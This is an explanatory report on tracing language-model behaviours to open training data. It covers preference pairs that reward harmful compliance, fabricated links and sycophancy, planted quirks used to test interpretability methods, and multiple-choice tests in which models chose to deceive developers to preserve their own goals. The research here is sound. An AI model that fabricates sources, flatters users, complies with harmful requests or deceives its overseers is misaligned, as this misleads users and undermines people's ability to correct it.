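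The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers call these entries features, and many respond to something recognisable, such as bold text or a refusal. A single feature can be too narrow to describe a behaviour, so the team grouped features that tend to be active together and treated each group as a concept.

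The team ran the pairs through a version of Llama-3.1-8B that it had fine-tuned on Dolci's instruction data, and recorded which concepts appeared in each answer. It grouped the pairs by the concepts that appeared in either answer, ignoring which answer the label favoured. It then checked, within each group, whether a concept appeared more often in the chosen or the rejected answers.

In simplified form, let $u_i$ be 1 if the concept appears only in the chosen answer of pair $i$, −1 if it appears only in the rejected answer, and 0 otherwise. The prediction for a group of pairs $B$ is

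$$\Delta = \operatorname{mean}_{i \in B}(u_i) - \operatorname{mean}_{i \notin B}(u_i)$$

Suppose a group has 100 pairs about weapons. In 40 of them only the rejected answer is a refusal, and in 10 only the chosen answer is. The group's average is $(10 - 40)/100 = -0.3$. If the average for refusals in the rest of the dataset is 0.05, $\Delta$ is $-0.3 - 0.05 = -0.35$, and DPO should make refusals rarer for requests about weapons. Subtracting the rest of the dataset's average is necessary because chosen answers are often longer and so tend to have more of every concept. The team also split the data in half and kept only the effects that had the same sign in both halves.

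A second version of the method groups the pairs by prompt instead. It can distinguish a dataset that rewards refusing dangerous requests from one that rewards refusing ordinary requests for advice.

The team then trained the model with DPO and measured how often each concept appeared in its answers to Dolci prompts before and after training. For the first version of the method, $R^2$ was 0.9, meaning the predictions accounted for 90 percent of the variation in how much the concepts changed. For the version that groups by prompt, it was 0.58. Many of those groups contain only about 0.1 percent of the data, too little to change the model much.

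The figure of 0.9 is impressive, but it supports only a narrow claim, because the same features were used to make the prediction and to measure the outcome, and the test prompts came from the dataset itself. It shows that DPO shifted the model's answers towards what distinguishes preferred from rejected responses in its training pairs, as DPO is designed to do. Judging whether the method can find changes that people would notice requires looking at the specific behaviours it found.

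### Weakened refusals and invented links

The most serious finding was that Dolci contains pairs in which the chosen answer goes along with a harmful request and the rejected answer refuses. Many of the requests use a fictional setting as an excuse. In one example from Goodfire, the user describes an imaginary world without ethics and asks the model to find a dealer who can discreetly supply a certain substance, and the chosen answer plays along.

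Bhalla and colleagues tested four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and found that all of them complied with harmful requests more often after DPO than before. (For the largest, they used Tülu 3's preference pairs instead of Dolci.) But the models also refused fewer harmless requests after DPO. Someone who wants to reduce harmful compliance without bringing back those refusals can't simply delete every pair that rewards compliance.

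In another group of pairs, the prompts asked for resources on sensitive topics. After DPO, the model included many more links in such answers, and the researchers found that almost all of them were made up. An annotator who doesn't click on links may well prefer an answer that includes them. The labels favoured answers that looked well sourced, and the model learned to produce them.

Nobody would have thought to test for some of the other findings. One group of prompts asked for stories in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, killing the fish nearby. The chosen answers described the scene in detail, while the rejected ones politely declined. After DPO, the model wrote such stories enthusiastically. It also began to praise users who sent it nonsensical theories of physics. However, the SFT model already scored high on general sycophancy benchmarks, and DPO changed those scores little,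 which agrees with Yang and colleagues' findings.

Once researchers have found an unwanted concept, they can remove the pairs that teach it. They can also keep the pairs and subtract a penalty from the reward:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, s(x,y)$$

Here $s(x,y)$ measures how strongly an answer shows the concept, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Other options are to push the model's activations towards the concept during training, or to add a prompt that asks for it. The push or the prompt then already accounts for the concept in the training answers, so the model is less likely to learn it as a general habit.

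The team first tried these fixes on a flaw it had planted. It changed 5 percent of the training data so that the answers brought up goblins, and the resulting model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to benchmark questions. All four kinds of fix substantially reduced the mentions.

The results on Dolci's own flaws were mixed. Changing the reward was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without adding needless refusals. For the invented links, the physics flattery, the odd fan fiction and the ability to name the benchmark a question came from, the best fix lowered the average each time, but the reduction was statistically reliable only for the links. The researchers filtered out the fan-fiction pairs they could find, and DPO still strengthened the behaviour somewhat. They then found a much larger group of similar examples in the SFT data,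 which the model had learned from before it saw the preference pairs, so removing those pairs couldn't undo that learning.

Goodfire has a commercial interest in these results because it sells Silico, a product that builds on the method. Ai2 (2026), also an interested party, says that besides a finished model, the work required the individual chosen and rejected answers, the intermediate checkpoints, the training recipes and a shared set of evaluations. Leon Bergen, one of the paper's main contributors, told Ai2 that because the researchers had these materials, "we didn't have to guess which parts of the pipeline contributed".

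This kind of work is possible even when some of the training data is secret. Much of the analysis used Llama-3.1-8B, whose pre-training text Meta has not released. The missing text was not needed because the aim was only to find what one preference dataset adds to a given model.

### How Olmo 3's values changed

In July 2026, researchers in MATS, an alignment research training programme, published a study that tracked Olmo 3's values through post-training. They gave each checkpoint nearly 44,000 requests that each forced a choice between two values without mentioning either. An AI judged which value each answer favoured, and the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model to rank 265 values from the results.

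The ranking changed most during the later round of SFT and during DPO. SFT moved safety-related values, such as sensitivity to trauma, up the ranking, and DPO moved them back down. Bhalla and colleagues found the same pattern with refusal tests.

The two measures are less independent than they look, because for some values a refusal counted as the most favourable answer. A model could therefore rank higher on those values just by refusing more. The researchers built a second test from requests that were unlikely to provoke refusals. The safety-related values still tended to move together in that test, so the changes involved more than refusals.

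The last stage, reinforcement learning, changed the ranking of values least but produced Olmo 3's largest jump on the opinion questions in Yang and colleagues' study. A ranking of values and a test of agreement evidently measure different things, so someone who used only one of them could attribute a behaviour to the wrong stage.

The MATS researchers also tried to predict the changes from the training data, and considered their results somewhat inconclusive. One prediction failed when they trained Olmo 3 with DPO on the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF. Their method predicted a safer model because the chosen answer in each pair is usually the safer one, but the model became less safe. Even the chosen answers, which a much older model had written, were more harmful than what Olmo 3 would have said by itself. Goodfire's method also relies on the contrast between chosen and rejected answers, so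 it could make the same mistake with pairs written by older models.

### Removing the examples blamed for a behaviour

Data attribution means estimating which training examples caused a behaviour. The ideal way to measure the influence of an example $z$ would be to train the model twice, once with $z$ and once without it:

$$I(z) = b(D) - b(D \setminus \{z\})$$

Here $D$ is the training data and $b(D)$ is how strongly a model trained on $D$ shows the behaviour. Measuring the effect of every preference pair in Dolci this way would take about 260,000 extra training runs, so researchers use estimates that need less compute. Influence functions estimate the effect from gradients, which describe how each example would change the model's parameters. Other methods compare activations or use a language model to pick out suspicious examples.

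Text matching is simpler still. Ai2's OLMoTrace tool links passages in a model's answers to matching text in its training data, and it works on any language model whose training data the user can access. As with leaked test questions, a match doesn't prove that the text caused the answer.

Researchers can test an estimate by removing the highest-scoring examples, retraining the model, and checking whether the behaviour declines more than it does when they remove the same number of examples at random.

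Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* reports a case in which removing training examples worked. After DPO, OLMo 2 7B complied with some harmful requests that its SFT version had refused, if the request included a formatting instruction such as a word limit. The researchers compared the activations for the two models' answers and averaged the differences into one direction. They then ranked the 378,000 training pairs by how closely the difference between the chosen and rejected answers matched that direction. The top-ranked pairs included harmful requests where the chosen answer complied and the rejected one refused.

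When the team removed the top 30,000 pairs and retrained, harmful answers fell by 63 percent. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers in those pairs reduced them by 78 percent but made the model slightly worse at mathematics. Twenty language models had written the answers in the dataset, and leaving out answers from the four worst models reduced the behaviour by 84 percent. The ranking cost about $30 in computing time, compared with $320 for a method that uses gradients and $500 for an AI judge. Those two methods did better than the ranking when the team removed only a few pairs, but worse when it removed 30,000.

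Attribution has also had some success with pre-training data. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes how Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty used influence functions to study Olmo 3's social reasoning, its ability to interpret people's feelings and intentions. They sampled about 5.7 million of the 1.26 billion documents in the pre-training corpus. Literature and other writing about people's lives had an unusually large influence on a test of social reasoning, while technical and scientific writing mattered more for three other tests. When the team made the model unlearn the most influential literary documents, its social reasoning score fell further than when it unlearned random documents from the same category.

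### When removal is no better than chance

Rosser and Lee expected removal to work for ordinary assistant habits too, and were surprised when it mostly didn't. They studied seven behaviours of Olmo 3, including using bold text, presenting both sides of a question, leaning towards liberal views, telling users their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests.

Repeating full SFT many times would have taken too much compute, so the researchers used a smaller run. They started from Olmo 3 after midtraining and trained it on about 25,000 examples, 1 percent of the instruction data for the reasoning model. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. For each behaviour, they ranked the examples with four kinds of attribution method, removed the top 10 or 25 percent, retrained, and tested the model on 100 questions.

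For most behaviours, removing the highest-scoring examples worked no better than removing random ones. Only around 50 examples, about 0.2 percent, contained anything like the phrase about valid feelings, but the model used the phrase as often as before after the team removed 2,500 examples. The team also deleted the bold markers from the training data, and the share of answers with bold text didn't fall.

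Refusal was the exception, because removing the highest-scoring examples weakened it more than removing random examples did. Training a model only on coding problems didn't make it refuse harmful requests more often, but adding the high-scoring examples back did.

The methods themselves were somewhat useful. To check them, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which make a model give harmful answers on unrelated topics, with 6,000 harmless conversations. They then used each method to choose 6,000 examples to remove.

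| How the examples were chosen | Financial examples removed | Harmful answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | none | 18.7% |
| At random | 50% | 13.9% |
| Influence functions | 71% | 12.2% |
| Comparing activations | 68% | 6.1% |
| A probe for the behaviour | 76% | 2.7% |
| An AI judge | 97% | 0% |
| The true labels | 100% | 0% |

The AI judge found nearly all of the bad examples, and removing them eliminated the behaviour. Influence functions found slightly more bad examples than comparing activations did, but removing the examples they selected reduced the behaviour much less. Testing a method therefore requires retraining without the examples it selects, not just counting the bad ones among them.

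Rosser and Lee offer two explanations for the failures on ordinary habits. The model may learn a habit from so many training examples that no small set is responsible for it. Or it may already have the habit before SFT, as part of an assistant character it picked up from conversations and worked solutions in the midtraining data. In that case, almost any assistant-like data would bring out the whole character, including the habit.

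An invented example shows how even a perfect attribution method could fail if the first explanation is right. Suppose 5,000 of the 25,000 examples show a habit, and any 500 of them are enough to teach it. Removing any one of them changes nothing, so $I(z)$ is zero for each, although together they are the whole cause of the habit. Removing the 2,500 clearest ones, a tenth of the dataset, still leaves 2,500, five times as many as it takes to teach the habit.

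Repetition of this kind can't explain the result for bold text, because the team had deleted the bold markers. It is also a poor explanation for the phrase about valid feelings, since the 2,500 removed examples could easily have included all 50 that used it. Other results also favour the second explanation. The model trained only on coding problems still presented both sides and leaned liberal. Removing examples worked somewhat better when the researchers started from a checkpoint without midtraining, especially for the phrase about feelings. They caution that confirming the explanation would take further work.

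The bold-text result also drew the most specific criticism. A reader who repeated the experiment reported that removing bold text from the right examples, not just the coding ones, did reduce the model's use of it. The reader also found that the starting model used bold text in 69 percent of answers when questions were in the chat format. Rosser and Lee had measured 29 percent before SFT and 96 percent after, so the increase to be explained may be smaller than they reported. Neither the original result nor the replication is conclusive. The reader had Claude do the work quickly, warned that it could be wrong in subtle ways, and asked the team to publish its code.

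Another limitation is that the model was only partly trained. By the team's measure, it gave usable answers as an assistant 49 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for the published Olmo 3 model and 14.5 percent for the model before SFT. A habit that seems impossible to remove from such a model might be removable after full training.

### Why refusals are easier to trace

Removing training examples worked in OLMo 2 and mostly failed in Olmo 3, but it affected refusals in both. A refusal can be identified in a training example, whereas a tone of voice or a habit of weighing both sides can come from almost anywhere in the data. In OLMo 2, the model refused certain requests before DPO and complied with them afterwards, and the dataset contained thousands of pairs that taught it to comply.

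Sycophancy seems mostly to be among the habits that are hard to trace. Yang and colleagues found that the share of Olmo 3's answers to open advice questions that validated the user's feelings rose from 26 to 84 percent during SFT. But the share was already 47 percent among the base model's coherent answers, so about a third of the rise comes from the model learning to answer coherently. Rosser and Lee, using a different version of Olmo 3, removed the SFT examples that seemed responsible for a similar habit, but the habit remained. A study can therefore identify the stage at which a behaviour appears without finding any examples whose removal would prevent it.

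Outsiders still need the data even to get a negative result. Rosser and Lee could not have removed any examples without Dolci, and the idea that a few bad examples cause each bad habit would have remained a plausible guess. Their results also affect which data is worth asking for. If a company published only its preference pairs, outsiders could probably find out why its model stopped refusing certain requests. To explain habits acquired during midtraining or pre-training, they would also need the data from those stages.

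## Changing the training data and retraining the model

With a public recipe, researchers can remove examples and retrain, as Goodfire did with OLMo 2, or they can add text, rewrite it, swap preference labels or replace every answer in a dataset. They keep the rest of the data, the code and the settings the same, train again, and compare the new model with the original. If the two differ by more than repeated runs of the same recipe do, the change in the data caused the difference.

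How much of the training researchers have to repeat depends on which data they change. If they change only the preference data, they can start from the published SFT checkpoint and repeat just the DPO stage. Changing the pre-training text means starting from random parameters, which takes far more compute.

Anyone with a model's weights can fine-tune it, but this is an imperfect substitute for retraining. Fine-tuning can add to what a model has learned, but it can't show how the model would have turned out without some of its data. It also presents the new examples together at the end of training, whereas a flaw that arises in ordinary training may come from examples scattered among hundreds of thousands of others.

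### Flaws planted during training or afterwards

A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately train to have a known flaw. Because they know the flaw, they can test whether methods that look inside a model find it. These methods have often done well, but in most tests the researchers had added the flaw to a finished model. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this made the flaws unrealistically easy to find.

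The researchers gave models three harmless quirks: treating false facts about baking cakes as true, favouring Italian food, and bringing up submarines whenever the subject was military. For the realistic version, they took OLMo 2 1B's checkpoint from before DPO and repeated the DPO stage on Ai2's own mixture of 378,301 preference pairs. They rewrote or added about 1.2 percent of the pairs for Italian food, 1.8 percent for submarines and 2.4 percent for cakes. In the cake pairs, the chosen and rejected answers differed only in the false fact.

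For the usual version, they trained the post-DPO checkpoint further to teach it the quirk, using preference pairs, conversations that showed the quirk, or invented documents, such as news articles, that mentioned it. They tried each kind of data alone and mixed with an equal amount of unrelated text. In all, there were seven training methods. Starting from this checkpoint, 368 preference pairs were enough to make the model bring up submarines.

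A flaw is easier to find if the model shows it more often, so the team adjusted the training until all versions of a quirk appeared at similar rates. On military prompts, the original model mentioned submarines 21 percent of the time. The model trained on altered DPO data did so 80.5 percent of the time, and the models trained afterwards on pairs or conversations did so 75 to 78 percent of the time.

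The team then tried four interpretability methods. One was the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. An AI investigator that hadn't been told the quirk had to identify it from the oracle's answers. The table shows how often the investigator succeeded, averaged over the quirks and two base models, OLMo 2 1B and Google's Gemma 3 1B.

| How the model got the quirk | Quirk identified |
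|---|---|
| Any of the seven training methods (average) | 41.1% |
| Altered pairs in the original DPO data | 10.8% |
| Distillation from a model with the quirk (average) | 16.3% |
| Distillation from a model that got the quirk through DPO afterwards | 6.0% |

The quirks from altered DPO data were also among the hardest to find with steering, in which researchers exaggerate the difference between the flawed model and an earlier one and then examine what the model writes. The other two methods, which translate activations into words, gave less consistent results. For Italian food, one of them found the quirk from altered DPO data more easily than some of the quirks added afterwards.

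Other choices also had effects that were hard to predict. The training method that made a quirk easiest to detect often differed between quirks, and the ranking of methods could change with the base model. Mixing in unrelated text, a common way to make such tests more realistic, lowered the oracles' accuracy in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Shuffling the training data barely changed the results, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the team had the resources to check this only for the cake quirk, which the detection methods seldom found.

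Part of the gap probably comes from the comparison model. By default, the methods compared each flawed model with the checkpoint it had started from. If the quirk was planted in the original DPO data, the two models also differ in everything else learned from DPO, whereas a quirk added afterwards is almost the only difference. The test is still fair, because a naturally occurring flaw would be just as hard to separate from the rest of training. But the low scores don't show that the model stores the quirk any differently.

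A study that adds a flaw after ordinary training and then finds it shows that its method can detect a recent, concentrated change. Its success rate is little guide to how well the method would find flaws that developed during ordinary training. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every method on models made in several ways, including distillation, with the quirk appearing equally often in each. Distillation needs no public training data and produced quirks at least as hard to find as those from altered DPO data, so not every future benchmark will need an open recipe. But researchers needed OLMo 2's preference data to learn how hard it was to find quirks produced by the more realistic method of altering DPO data.

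The experiment used models with about 1 billion parameters and changed only the DPO stage. The team expects flaws from earlier training stages to be even harder to detect, but hasn't tested this. Deception might also leave different traces than a fondness for submarines does.

### Sycophancy from pairs that don't show it

Researchers can also use retraining to explain flaws that nobody introduced on purpose. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) traced sycophantic agreement to how Ai2 made Olmo 3's preference pairs.

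For 125,000 of the 260,000 pairs, Ai2 used a shortcut called delta learning. A large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every chosen answer, and a very small one from the same family, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected answer, without a judge comparing them. For another 125,000 pairs, GPT-4.1 judged answers from a pool of 23 models. The remaining 10,000 pairs were longer conversations.

The team tested sycophancy with 1,000 factual questions that every model in the study answered correctly at first. The user then objected in one of 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to an order to admit the mistake. The team measured the share of correct answers that the model changed to wrong ones. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, that share rose from 12 percent after SFT to 32 percent after DPO, a much larger increase than Yang and colleagues saw at that stage with a different set of rebuttals.

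Blank and colleagues then repeated the DPO stage on parts of the data. The GPT-judged pairs alone produced less than half of the increase. The delta-learning pairs alone raised the score to 35 percent. When the team swapped the chosen and rejected labels in those pairs, the score fell to 0.6 percent, so the model almost never gave in.

A short calculation shows how the labels can have this effect. Let $p_C(y)$ be the probability that the large model writes answer $y$, and $p_R(y)$ the probability that the small one does. Given two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$, one from each model, the probability that $y_1$ is the chosen one is

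$$\frac{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2)}{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2)+p_C(y_2)\,p_R(y_1)} = \sigma\!\left(\ln\frac{p_C(y_1)}{p_R(y_1)} - \ln\frac{p_C(y_2)}{p_R(y_2)}\right)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the reward $r(y) = \ln\big(p_C(y)/p_R(y)\big)$. DPO on such pairs therefore rewards whatever the large model is more likely to write than the small one, including bad habits such as giving in to objections, which Qwen3-32B did 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B.

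The formula describes only answers to the prompts in the dataset, and hardly any of those prompts contain a user objecting to an answer. The evidence that the habit carries over to such objections comes from an experiment. The team had nine models from three families write new answers to the delta-learning prompts, combined the answers into different chosen–rejected pairings, and trained 15 models on them. The logarithm of the ratio between the sycophancy rates of the two models that wrote the answers in each pairing accounted for 76 percent of the variation in the trained models' sycophancy. Larger models tended to be more sycophantic, so part of this relationship may reflect the difference in size between those two models.

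The result held for a second model, Tülu 3 8B. Its published DPO stage, which used pairs labelled by a GPT judge, made it slightly less sycophantic. When the team had the two Qwen models write new answers to the same prompts, DPO on those answers more than doubled its sycophancy. Six other methods that train on the contrast between chosen and rejected answers raised Olmo 3's sycophancy at least as much as DPO did. Plain SFT on the chosen answers had less than half the effect, so most of the effect depends on the contrast with the rejected answers.

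A careful reader of the pairs would find nothing wrong and would expect the dataset to make a model less sycophantic. Only 4 percent of the pairs are conversations with more than one turn. A search found 11 in which the user corrects a fact, and the model did not abandon a correct answer in any of them. An AI judge found that about 6 percent of chosen answers and about 6 percent of rejected ones endorsed the user's stance. When only one of the two answers endorsed a false claim by the user, it was the chosen one 10.6 percent of the time.

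Automatic filtering also did little to reduce sycophancy. Blank and colleagues ranked the pairs with the method Goodfire had used on OLMo 2 and removed up to 60,000 of them. About 75,000 randomly chosen delta-learning pairs were enough to produce the full effect on sycophancy. Its source seems to be spread thinly across the data, which is one of the explanations Rosser and Lee gave for why their own removals failed.

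The team could identify the cause because they had a record of which model wrote each answer and could retrain. Tülu 3's dataset doesn't include that record, so the team couldn't calculate how sycophantic the models that wrote its answers had been. A developer who publishes preference pairs without naming the models that wrote them leaves out information that may matter more than the text. The study covers only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, two training recipes and one kind of sycophancy, but its advice is easy to follow. Developers can choose models that are about equally sycophantic to write the answers, or draw the answers from a large pool of models.

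### Leaving a subject out of pre-training

Preference training comes after a model has acquired most of its knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) asked whether an open-weight model would be safer if it had never been trained on certain hazardous material. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with and some without text related to dangerous uses of biology.

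Their filter first searched every document for terms from a list. The stricter version removed every document it flagged, 8.42 percent of those in pre-training and 9.36 percent in the shorter stage that followed. In the milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents from that later stage and restored about half of them. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training.

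The team measured the models' knowledge with a public multiple-choice benchmark that stands in for dangerous information. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing, so the team removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On the remaining questions, the filtered models did clearly worse than the unfiltered one, and they scored no better than chance when they had to assess each answer without seeing the others. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

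People who have a model's weights can try to teach it the material that was filtered out of its training data. The filtered models resisted such training for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as long as models that were trained on the material and had safeguards added afterwards. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles was enough to restore the knowledge in those safeguarded models. Fine-tuning therefore can't replace retraining here, because it hid the knowledge without removing it.

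Filtering has limits. The models could still use hazardous information when someone put it in the prompt, and no defence withstood the combination of such prompts and further training. 10,000 training steps is also not very many. O'Brien and colleagues concede that an attacker who can run a hundred steps could easily run thousands more, and they expect collecting good training text to be the harder part. They tested only base models, which had not been through instruction training.

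The team released its models and code but withheld the text it had filtered out. Companies had shared less at the time. Several had mentioned filtering harmful content from pre-training data, but none had said precisely what it removed or how it checked the result.

O'Brien and colleagues also doubt that filtering works for tendencies such as producing toxic text. A fact may appear in only a few documents, but a model can show a tendency without any precise knowledge. The model may even need examples of bad behaviour in its training data to learn to avoid it.

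### What models read about AI

The web is full of stories and research about AI systems that deceive people or resist being shut down. A model that learns to play an AI assistant might copy that behavior. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this with four 6.9-billion-parameter models. They reused the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance* as their baseline and trained a second model without most text about AI. For the other two, they kept that text and added synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well in high-stakes situations.

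Each test question described a situation and offered two actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving the developers to preserve the model's own goals. The team had written the synthetic documents to match the questions drawn from articles. Other questions came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

| Training data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
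|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered (baseline) | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The evidence that positive examples help is much stronger than the evidence that negative ones do harm. Guessing would score 50 percent, so the rise from 45 to 51 only takes the model from slightly better than chance to about chance. The textbook questions show no rise. The positive documents helped even on questions they didn't match, but the same AI model wrote both sets of questions in the same format, so the textbook questions aren't a fully independent test.

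All four models then went through the same SFT and DPO. With a system message asking for good behaviour, the baseline still chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time, while the model trained with positive documents chose it 9 percent of the time. The model trained with negative documents also did better than the baseline. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to train away, which fits O'Brien and colleagues' guess about tendencies. The positive documents lowered average scores on general ability tests by 2 to 4 points.

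Each run took about 20,000 hours on an H100 graphics processor, so the team trained each model only once and can't say how much the results would vary by chance. The tests consist of questions about what a model would do, so they don't measure how it actually behaves. The post-training also included no reinforcement learning.

Adding the positive documents only near the end of base training worked almost as well as including them throughout. If that result holds, developers could use an existing base model. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They trained 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of Olmo 3's public pre-training data, and added short first-person comments to about a tenth of the documents, each evaluating the content against a written set of values. They included the comments throughout pre-training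 for one model and only at the end for another, but trained both on exactly the same text.

The model trained on the comments throughout followed the written values more closely and chose better in moral dilemmas that its training hadn't covered. It led the other model in those dilemmas by about 4 points in the smaller pair of models and 19 in the larger pair. Late comments worked at least as well for resisting attempts to trick a model into harmful answers. The two studies used different texts and tests, which may explain their different results on timing. The benefits in Minder and colleagues' study also shrank when the post-training answers didn't match the character from pre-training.

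The strongest challenge concerns the training that follows the added text. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) used models with up to 110 billion parameters and an invented world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships. They trained the largest model on 190 million tokens of documents about AI dispatchers that follow a charter of fair rules regardless of cost. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the crew the charter required was also the cheapest.

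When the charter's crew and the cheapest crew later differed, the model chose the charter's crew 90 percent of the time. The team then replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples, 2 percent, with ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the charter. The figure fell to 13 percent, although the model still endorsed the charter in conversation. "Two percent" makes the model's behaviour seem easier to change than it was, because those 164 were the only fine-tuning examples that showed which motive should take priority. But real post-training data contains mistakes, and 164 bad examples would be easy to miss.

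The documents were also only partly effective for rules that the fine-tuning never demonstrated. On those, the largest model chose correctly 53 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for a model that wasn't trained on documents about the charter. In a smaller model, replacing supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning cut the documents' effect from 34 points to 8. These experiments mostly used one run per condition. They also added the documents to finished base models, so they don't test the effect of including such text from the start of pre-training.

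According to Baines and colleagues, OpenAI researchers reported in March 2026 that such effects tend to disappear during training for reasoning, while Anthropic researchers reported in May that the effects can survive reinforcement learning. Baines and colleagues built their method from public descriptions and expect that the leading companies have better ones. Outsiders can't test those methods without knowing what text the companies add and what training follows it.

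## What data and compute cost, and the research academic groups can afford

Researchers who can't see a company's preference data could, in principle, pay people to produce new data. Few do, and the price is only part of the reason. Lambert's textbook describes what buying this data involves.

### Buying human comparisons

A buyer first has to find a vendor, a company that recruits and manages annotators. Good vendors have more demand than they can meet, so they favour well-known customers with large budgets. They often discount the first batches, hoping for repeat business. A university that wants one dataset has little to offer them. Lambert adds that some vendors have delivered what they promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action.

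The buyer and the vendor then agree on instructions and a schedule. Buyers have to book annotators for mathematics or code weeks ahead. If the buyer's model isn't ready in time, the buyer can't simply postpone, because the vendor has planned its workforce around the agreed dates.

In Lambert's example, a small contract costs about $500,000 and runs for six weeks, with weekly deliveries. The early weeks are mostly for calibration, and the team hopes the new data will visibly improve the model by week four or five.

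That timetable works only if the team can train on the data and measure the result as soon as the first batch arrives. Suppose the annotators have been picking the longer answer regardless of quality. The team might not notice this, or know how to change the instructions, until it has trained a reward model on the batch, used it to train the language model, and seen that the answers have become longer but no better. Each week of the contract costs about $83,000, so a team that spends the first three weeks getting its software to run pays about $250,000 for comparisons made under faulty instructions.

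The team also has to supply the answers that annotators compare, and for on-policy data these should come from its latest model. If training hasn't worked by week five, the annotators keep comparing answers from a model that the team doesn't trust. Lambert thinks even experienced companies probably spend millions of dollars on comparisons that never contribute to a final model.

### What the comparisons cost

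In *The state of post-training in 2025*, a January 2025 post on his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert put the price of a human comparison at roughly $5 to $20. At those prices, a $500,000 contract buys 25,000 to 100,000 comparisons, before the team discards any. The table applies the same prices to three datasets from earlier sections. It shows what similar human data would cost to buy, not what the developers paid.

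| Dataset | Comparisons | Cost at $5 to $20 each |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic, 2022) | about 160,000 | $0.8 million to $3.2 million |
| Olmo 3's preference pairs (Ai2, 2025) | about 260,000 | $1.3 million to $5.2 million |
| Llama 2 (Meta, 2023) | about 1.4 million | $7 million to $28 million |

Prices may have changed since, but they would have to fall a long way before an ordinary research grant could cover even the smallest of these. Lambert also guessed that Meta spent $10 million to $20 million on all of Llama 2's post-training, including staff. That is consistent with the last row, but both numbers are his, so neither confirms the other. He guessed more than $50 million for Llama 3.1, which had a similar amount of preference data but a post-training team of about 200 people.

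Ai2 has far more money than most academic groups, but it didn't buy human comparisons for Tülu 3. "We do not have the money," Lambert said in *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM Post-Training*, a late 2024 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The team used AI-generated labels instead, which he said cost less than a cent each.

*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) compares computing research at 146 leading American research universities. In the states that the National Science Foundation (NSF) has singled out for help in competing for research money, the median university spent $6.1 million a year on all its computing research. In the other states, the median was $14.9 million. A $500,000 contract would take about 8 percent of the smaller budget and 3 percent of the larger one. Grants to pay for such a contract have also become harder to win. NSF funded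 19 percent of proposals in fiscal 2025, down from 26 percent the year before.

### The computers academics have

Training mostly runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. In April 2024, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues asked 50 academic researchers what they could use for one experiment (*$100K or 100 Days*, 2024). The typical answer was four GPUs for a few days, while better-equipped researchers could use four for weeks. About 85 percent had no budget for renting computers in the cloud, and 41 percent said that their institution's cluster couldn't spread one job over several machines. At the low end, a liberal arts college had no cluster, only a desktop computer with four gaming-class GPUs.

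Fifty people recruited through social media and academic message boards are a weak sample, but larger studies have since found much the same. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, examined 5,889 conference papers about large models and surveyed 229 first authors. The median paper used four GPUs. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, extracted hardware details from 13,921 papers at three leading conferences on language processing. Of the papers from 2025 that reported a GPU count, 11.7 percent used nine or more.

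Both studies include papers from companies, and both probably undercount GPUs. Only 38.5 percent of the papers in Chen and colleagues' collection named both the type and the number of GPUs. Of the authors Hao and colleagues asked, 46 percent had used more GPUs than their paper reported and 15 percent fewer. Some hadn't counted the GPUs they used for experiments that didn't make it into the paper.

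In Chen and colleagues' data, the speed of the median paper's hardware rose about 14-fold in five years, from 91 trillion operations a second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, which is about the speed of four Nvidia A100 chips. Allen and Taufer cite an estimate that the computing used to train notable models doubles roughly every five months, which would compound to about 4,000-fold over the same period. The comparison is rough because the first figure measures a machine's speed and the second measures the total work in a training run, but that difference is far too small to explain the gap.

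Khandelwal and colleagues estimated how long complete training runs would take on academic hardware by timing short stretches of training. The table gives their estimates, in days, for pre-training Pythia models. The H100 chip succeeded the A100.

| Parameters | Four A100s | Eight A100s | Four H100s | Eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 12 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| 1 billion | 18 | 9 | 8 | 4 |
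| 2.8 billion | 71 | 35 | 31 | 15 |
| 6.9 billion | 170 | 77 | 69 | 32 |

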